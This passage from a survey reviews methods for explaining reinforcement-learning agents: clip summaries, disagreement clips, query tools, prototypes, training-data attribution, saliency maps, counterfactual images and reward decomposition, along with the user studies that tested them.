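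Narayan notes that earlier teaching methods seem to improve people's understanding of nuanced policies only up to a point, and tried adding incorrect demonstrations for participants to correct. Seeing these and putting their reasoning into words helped participants retain the policy over time. But the study's two robots had simple rewards, each a weighted sum of a few features, and one robot worked on a grid of only twelve squares. If people need this much teaching to understand such simple robots, a handful of clips is unlikely to let them predict an Atari agent move by move.

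*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) selects demonstrations based on an estimate of what the viewer currently believes about the agent's reward. *From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces clips with written summaries, and tests them by having people match each summary to a video of a goal-directed, a short-sighted or a random agent. Telling three such different agents apart is much easier than predicting an agent's next action.

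### Showing where two agents disagree

Summarising agents separately, with clips of each one's most important moments, can make two different agents look alike. If both are competent, they will probably face those moments in similar situations and make the same good choice. The clips will then match even if the agents behave differently the rest of the time.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) shows the moments when two agents would act differently. One agent plays while the program checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the other agent play from there for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns to the first agent's game. The agents later swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations come up.

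Many disagreements don't matter. For example, two drivers may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The method therefore ranks disagreements by the difference in value between the states the agents reach after the extra steps. Q-values from different agents can be on different scales, so the method first rescales each agent's values to between 0 and 1. It then values each final state by adding both agents' rescaled estimates, so a disagreement ranks highly if both estimates are high for one agent's final state and low for the other's.

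The researchers tested this with three agents for a version of Frogger, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. In all three pairings, the participants who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips (74 participants in total). Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was "very indecisive", apparently because one of only five clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

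Disagreement clips can mislead in the same way. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers gave more weight to goals such as speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement clips led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS clips in one of two comparisons, largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver all happened to show it in the bottom lane. In the other comparison, the disagreement clips of the driver that prioritised a clear road happened to show it with no cars ahead, so it could drive fast and seemed to give distance less weight than it did.

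Two agents can act differently because one is less skilled or because they have different preferences. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) tries to isolate differences in preference. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022), the method keeps only disagreements in which both agents are confident and give similar values to the current state and to the outcomes.

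### Letting the viewer ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose what to see, whereas in all the methods above the algorithm chooses. For a driving agent, the user picks conditions from drop-down menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4". The system translates these into a formal logic for sequences of events and searches a library of recorded play for matching clips. After watching the clips, the user can change the query to test a new idea.

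In a usability study with 40 people who had no training in logic, about 90% answered correctly on four of six questions that involved matching queries to clips or descriptions. Guessing would have given 25%.

In the more important test, thirteen graduate students tried to identify what triggered a planted fault. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. The students first saw two videos of the fault and guessed its trigger. Eight then used ASQ-IT to check their guesses, and five watched clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Answers earned up to three points.

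The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight students using ASQ-IT named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five using HIGHLIGHTS, although four of those five had included it among their first guesses. The HIGHLIGHTS group watched more clips on average, 47 against 30, but could not request clips that would confirm or rule out a guess. One student said that even a hundred videos would not help "because I need to refute". Others complained that the clips showed the moments just before a crash but not the event that caused it.

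The groups were tiny and started from different scores, so the exact numbers mean little. But the advantage has a clear reason: a viewer has to see what happens in the other lanes to find out whether lane 2 matters, and a summary of the most important moments may never show that.

This method also needs named variables. Someone has to write a small program for every condition on the menu, and the programs for the driving task read the positions and speeds of the cars directly. If the agent saw only images, an object detector would first have to extract such variables. Its errors would do less harm here than when it supplies the inputs to a decision tree, because a viewer can often see that a clip doesn't match the query. But the viewer wouldn't notice if the detector wrongly left a clip out.

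### What the important moments leave out

A summary of extreme moments doesn't show how often they occur. Five narrow escapes could come from a reckless agent or from a careful one that played 50 games. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries also show how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) widens the selection to include common and rare situations, states in which the agent is unsure, and states that are much better or worse than those around them. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that even these rules miss some useful moments, such as when an agent changes its goal or responds to an unexpected event.

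The selection also relies on the agent's Q-values, which can be wrong in the very states where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose an undertrained Pac-Man agent has not learned that ghosts are deadly. With a ghost close on the left, its Q-values might be 300, 290 and 280 for the safe moves and 310 for moving left. The agent walks into the ghost, but the state's importance is only 30 instead of 280, so the two-clip summary leaves out the fatal mistake. Viewers would have to notice that no clip shows the agent next to a ghost on that side, and the Pong study suggests that people are bad at noticing such gaps. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help unless they all share the same blind spot.

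Researchers have also added saliency maps to the clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds a breakdown of the expected reward instead. Neither addition shows moments that the selection left out.

Summarizing each agent separately can also mislead readers about a team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that the most likely task sequences for individual agents, when combined, may not be what the team is most likely to do. Participants answered questions about coordination better when given a summary of the joint behaviour.

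Clips work for games and driving because people can take in the scene at a glance, but Gajcin and Dusparic consider them unsuitable for tasks such as personal assistance. The HIV task shows the difficulty, because it used bar charts and some participants simply compared their shapes.

Viewers also can't easily tell when a summary has misled them. When participants in Amir and Amir's study compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose correctly much more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

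## Why do such examples not explain a single decision, and what does?

A clip shows what an agent did in a situation, but not which part of the image its choice depended on. For example, one Pong agent might move its paddle towards the height of the ball, while another moves it towards the height of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong the opponent follows the ball closely, so both agents make almost the same moves.

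Let $b$, $o$ and $p$ be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle. The ball-follower moves up if $b > p$ and down if $b < p$. The opponent-follower does the same with $o$ in place of $b$. If the agent's paddle is at 30 and the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at 60, both agents move up. As long as $b = o$, every clip fits both rules equally well. Now suppose the opponent's paddle freezes at 60 while the ball drops to 10. Starting from 30, the ball-follower moves down and returns the ball, but the opponent-follower moves up and misses it.

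Choosing better clips of ordinary play doesn't help. HIGHLIGHTS selects moments by their Q-values, which can be the same for two agents that play alike, so their summaries will match. Searching for moments where the agents disagree turns up hardly any. In the real game the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so the agents would sometimes differ for a frame or two, but these moments rarely affect the score and would rank low. Clips from a modified game would distinguish the agents immediately, but someone would first have to suspect that one of them relies on the opponent's paddle.

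A summary also covers very few states. Five clips of 40 steps contain only 200 steps from 50 games. To explain a decision at any other moment, the viewer must generalise from the clips, and participants in the study by Lage and colleagues got more than half of such predictions wrong. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, who build such summaries themselves, acknowledge in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021) that demonstrations show an agent's overall strategy but not which information it considered in a particular situation.

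A small tree describes the whole policy and also explains each decision. The ball-follower's tree has two leaves and one test, whether the ball is above the paddle, and the branch that a given state takes explains the move made there. The opponent-follower's tree has a different test, so a reader can tell the agents apart without watching them play. This works only if the tree itself is the agent, because a tree distilled from a network's ordinary play may test the height that the network ignores.

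### Examples that do address single decisions

Examples may sometimes explain a single decision. Some methods start from that decision and look for states or episodes relevant to it.

Luss and colleagues explain a move by where the agent is heading. Their method collects the states the agent could reach within a fixed number of moves and links them by how likely the agent is to go from one to the next. It then groups states connected by likely paths and, within each group, picks out "strategic states" through which many paths leave the group. In a grid world with four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the strategic states are the doors. The method can then explain a step to the right as a move toward a particular door.

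The look-ahead has to be short because the number of states can grow exponentially. With five actions, six moves could lead to 15,625 states. In Pac-Man many of these are duplicates, so the growth is closer to that of a game with two or three actions, which would give 64 to 729 states. A destination is a useful answer to "why did it go right?", but it doesn't distinguish the two Pong agents, since both are heading for the place where the paddle meets the ball.

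### Policies that compare the image with prototypes

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, make the examples part of the decision. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps a trained agent's image layers but chooses actions by comparing the current state with a few stored example states, called prototypes. They report that this did not reduce performance, and that people in a user study calibrated their trust better with PW-Net than with standard explanations or none.

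Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation. The score of action $i$ is

$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\log\frac{d_{i,j}^2+1}{d_{i,j}^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d_{i,j}$ is the distance between the network's encoding of the current state and its encoding of prototype $j$ for that action, $W'_{i,j}$ is a weight set by hand, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Suppose "up" and "down" have one prototype each, both weights are 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If the current frame is at distance 0.5 from the "up" prototype and 2 from the "down" prototype, the scores are 1.57 and 0.22, and the agent moves up. The explanation is the picture of the "up" prototype, and unlike a clip in a summary, this picture really did enter into the calculation.

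People chose the prototypes in the original method, but Vamshi and Yang automate this step. They run the agent, record its encoded states and actions, and train a small network to place states with the same action close together while keeping the local structure of the data. The network also learns a typical point for each action, and the recorded state nearest to that point becomes the prototype. The table shows the average rewards for the two tasks with image inputs.

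| Choice of prototypes | Car Racing | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic method | 220.91 | 14.96 |
| Chosen by people | 220.72 | 10.72 |
| Learned together with the policy | −10.23 | 8.64 |
| Cluster centres for each action | −1.56 | −19.47 |
| Original agent, no prototypes | 219.56 | 12.07 |

A prototype policy can play from pixels, whereas the researchers list VIPER as not applicable to these tasks. The choice of prototypes matters a great deal, since the cluster centres ruined both agents. The lead over human-chosen prototypes in Pong is less certain, because Vamshi and Yang took the score for those prototypes from the earlier paper but measured the original agent again. The wrapped agent beats the original by almost three points, so it probably plays somewhat differently, and its prototypes explain it better than they explain the original.

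In their user study, 25 people saw the prototypes for the racing car and another 25 saw only a sentence saying that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. Ten came from the normal track, where it drove well, and ten from a modified track with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed. The groups gave similar ratings for the normal track. On the modified one, the prototype group was more alert to the failures, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. This is a better test than a trust rating because each scene had a right answer. But the control group had no pictures, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing what normal driving looks like.

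Prototypes don't show which cue the agent uses. In a typical "up" prototype from Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both above the agent's paddle. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent could have this same prototype, and every ordinary state could be equally close to it for both agents. The reader sees that two frames are similar to the network but not which features make them similar, and frames that look alike to a person may be far apart in the network's encoding. *ProtoX*, a related method for explaining already trained agents, also accounts for the opposite case by separating visual similarity from "scenario similarity", which covers states that look different but lead to the same action.

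### Tracing a decision to the training data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for examples in the agent's past. Their method is mainly for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed store of recorded episodes, or trajectories. It encodes the trajectories as lists of numbers, groups similar ones into clusters, and estimates how sensitive a decision is to each cluster. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, describes the method as training smaller policies without particular trajectories and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing ones.

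For example, a robot in a grid world might turn left at a junction. If an agent trained without the episodes that passed through the left-hand corridor turns right there, those episodes help explain the left turn. People seem to be poor at guessing such links. In a study on a simple navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues found that participants attributed decisions to the wrong factors 30% of the time on average and overlooked important trajectories.

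Such examples show where a learned behavior came from, but not what in the present image triggered the action. A move by either of the two Pong agents could therefore be traced to the same recorded rallies. Redundant data can also hide a cause. If two clusters each contain enough episodes to teach the left turn, removing only one changes nothing, so neither is identified as a cause.

Removing data can also have side effects. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested several claims, including that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value of the starting state. If it does, the retrained agent may choose a different action because it is weaker overall, not because it lacks something specific that the removed trajectories taught. A second replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, covered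 a grid world, Seaquest and half-cheetah, so the method is not limited to small states. But it needs access to the training data, and an agent that learns by playing would have gathered different data if some of its early episodes had been missing.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is the usual tool for finding out what mattered in the current image. Saulières counts 32 works that make these maps for reinforcement-learning agents and divides the methods into three types. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and run the network again. Attention methods, which account for 15 of the 32 works, display weights that the network uses to combine parts of the image.

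Perturbation is the easiest to follow. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe an earlier method that blurs the image around one point, passes the blurred image to the agent, and measures the change in its action probabilities:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert^2$$

Here $s'$ is the blurred version of $s$. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. In principle, the heat map distinguishes the two Pong agents, because blurring the ball would change the ball-follower's decision but not the opponent-follower's.

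However, a change in output may be unrelated to the action being explained. Puri and colleagues illustrate this by removing chess pieces one at a time. Removing a player's queen makes almost every move worse, so a method that measures the drop in the chosen move's Q-value marks the queen as important even if it had nothing to do with the move.

Their own method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares, using a softmax function, and measures how far the chosen move's share falls. Call this $\Delta p$. It then measures how much the other moves change relative to one another, as a divergence $D$, and computes

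$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score is high only if the chosen move becomes less favored relative to the alternatives, while the alternatives stay the same relative to one another. In a hypothetical example, the agent has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and plays the first.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA score |
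|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA correctly ignores the queen and gives the knight the highest score. Puri and colleagues regard a piece as irrelevant if removing it only improves other moves, as is the case with the pawn. The formula is supposed to reduce the score of such a piece, but it barely reduces the pawn's. Yet without the pawn, this agent would have played the second move, so the pawn fully explains why the agent preferred the first move to the second, though not what makes the first move good.

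The researchers tested the maps on 40 chess players, who tried to solve 15 puzzles. They solved 56.7% without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps, and 40.8% and 24.6% with maps from two older methods. With the last of these, people solved fewer than half as many puzzles as with no map and took longer, although the paper describes it as marginally better than no map. So a bad saliency map can be considerably worse than none. The study shows that SARFA's maps pointed people towards the pieces that matter in the position. It doesn't show whether the maps also reflected how the agent chose its move, because a map of the right pieces would help a player whatever the agent was doing.

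### From a heat map to a claim about the agent

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers conclude from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. For 40 of these claims, researchers used the map to propose an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

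They then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which every object can be moved. Blurring pixels, by contrast, can produce images that the game would never show, and the network's output on those images may mean little.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels, which would mean that a tunnel elsewhere should be highlighted too. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways and by mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The highlight didn't reliably follow the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

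The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the score on the screen was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, some much more than others, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered but gave little indication of how it mattered.

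The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. In 1,000 frames of normal play, the link between distance and saliency was weak and inconsistent. One of the five enemies did seem more salient when it was near, with a correlation of −0.275, but the correlation shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves. The original correlation probably came from something else in the game that changed along with the distance.

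Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, and it doesn't show that the maps misreport which pixels affect the output. The problem is inferring from "these pixels matter here" that "the agent aims at tunnels", which is a claim about many other states. Saliency maps failed to reveal the Pong shortcut for the same reason.

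### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a picture changed until the agent would act differently. If Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest way to a pill, it may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have found that way. If the agent takes the shortest way when the ghost is removed from the picture, the ghost was the reason.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generate such pictures with a method designed to turn one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras. Here each action defines a kind of image. All the frames in which the agent goes left form one group, all those in which it goes right form another, and so on. A network called the generator receives a frame and a target action and draws a new frame. Training balances three aims:

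$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The first term penalises frames that a second network can tell apart from real ones. The second penalises frames that do not seem to belong to the target action. The third penalises any difference between the starting frame and the new frame translated back to the original action, which discourages unnecessary changes. The weights $\lambda$ balance the terms.

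The training frames come from the agent's own play, with one action in five chosen at random to add variety. The researchers leave out the frames with random actions, remove duplicates and use equal numbers of frames for each action. Without this cleaning, the share of pictures that had the intended effect on one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

That share, called validity, is the most important check, because a counterfactual that doesn't change the agent's action is false. Validity ranged from 46% to 70% for five agents in Pac-Man and Space Invaders, while the only earlier method for image-based agents reached 17% to 28%. The newer results are well above chance, given five or six possible actions, but about half of the explanations are still wrong for some agents. One reason may be that the generator is trained without querying the agent, using a second network's predictions of what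 the agent would do. The generator also produces only one frame, which the researchers copy four times to make a full input, so nothing in the altered scene appears to move.

In the user study, one Pac-Man agent was rewarded for the normal score, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five important states for each agent, chosen with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Some also had a slider that gradually turned each state into its counterfactual. All participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, for up to three points in total. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's score was statistically significantly higher than the other two.

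The gain may be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded participants who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. This left 23 of the 30 people recruited for the new method and all 30 in the control group, so those who remained in the new method's group may have been more careful on average.

Understanding the agents better did not help people choose between them. The groups did not differ significantly when participants picked an agent to score more points or survive longer. The researchers suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that a Pac-Man that lives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts. Counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either, and several complained about flaws in the pictures.

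A picture in which only the ball has moved would distinguish the two Pong agents. But ordinary play includes hardly any frames with the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights. The first term of the generator's training objective favours realistic frames, so a generator trained on ordinary play tends to move both together, which would leave the question open. The third term discourages extra changes, and nobody can predict which term will have the stronger effect. It is safer to move the ball in the game's own code, as Atrey and colleagues did with bricks and enemies.

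Gajcin and Dusparic raise a broader objection to borrowing counterfactuals from image classification. An agent's action is part of a sequence and can depend on its goals and plans as well as on the current state. A taxi agent may turn left because it is still looking for a passenger, and no small change to the street scene would explain the turn.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition explains a decision by what the agent expects to gain from it. The designer splits the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. It chooses the action with the highest sum:

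$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a driving agent earns separate rewards for keeping to the right-hand lane, changing lanes and speeding up. For "move right", it expects 6, 2 and 1 from these, a total of 9. For "go faster", it expects 3, 1 and 4, a total of 8. It moves right, mainly because it expects more reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, even though it expects going faster to earn more for speed. The agent used these numbers to decide, so there is no separate model that might misrepresent it. A larger image doesn't make them harder to read, since there is still one number for each pair of action and reward.

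Reward decomposition requires designers to split the reward before training, and it helps only if the reward has meaningful parts. In Pong, these would be points won and points lost. The agent that follows the ball and the one that follows the opponent would expect the same amounts of each in ordinary play, so the bars showing their expected rewards would match. Reward decomposition therefore explains what the agent was trying to achieve, but not which part of the image it relied on.

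### Adding local explanations to summaries

Clips and local explanations give different information, so it makes sense to show them together. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this combination with 133 participants, using saliency maps as the local explanations. They trained three Pac-Man agents on pixels. One received the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught. Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of randomly sampled moments, with or without overlaid saliency maps.

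The method that produced the maps starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. The contributions in each layer add up to the original output.

The choice of clips made a larger difference than adding saliency maps. When people selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, they scored 2.5 on average with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 1.5 with random clips. With saliency maps added, the score was about the same for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, at 2.55, and lower for random clips, at 0.73. When asked to pick the better of two agents, people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips alone were right in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for people with random clips alone.

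The maps did seem to help people describe the agents' strategies in their own words. The average score for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips rose from 1.50 to 2.13 with the maps, mainly because more people noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.088$). Huber and colleagues conclude that the clips helped people recognise an agent's goals and the maps helped them see what it attends to. Most participants never mentioned the maps when justifying their answers. Some found the highlights hard to follow in a moving video, and one didn't know whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or concentrate on a small area.

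In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with bar charts of the reward components. They used a motorway simulation with 25 input numbers and Pac-Man with pixel input, and analysed answers from 127 and 159 people respectively. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to speed or to driving in the right-hand lane. The groups with bar charts saw still images instead of videos, so they had less context.

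Even so, the bar charts significantly improved the answers in both environments, while HIGHLIGHTS clips improved on random ones only in Pac-Man. Across all the agents, bar charts with HIGHLIGHTS clips were no better than bar charts with randomly chosen states. Adding the HIGHLIGHTS clips may have helped when an agent's rewards were close, as with a driver that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified this driver's priorities correctly 55% of the time with bar charts and HIGHLIGHTS clips, 44% with bar charts and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone.

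The researchers admit that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well, because they asked people about priorities and its bar charts of rewards show priorities almost directly. The earlier study asked which objects mattered to an agent, and such charts wouldn't necessarily reveal that. The two results therefore don't show that reward decomposition is the better explanation in general.

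Neither study asked people to explain or predict a single decision, although that is what local explanations are for. Huber, Weitz and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which people used saliency maps to predict an agent's next action, and neither found a clear advantage from the maps.
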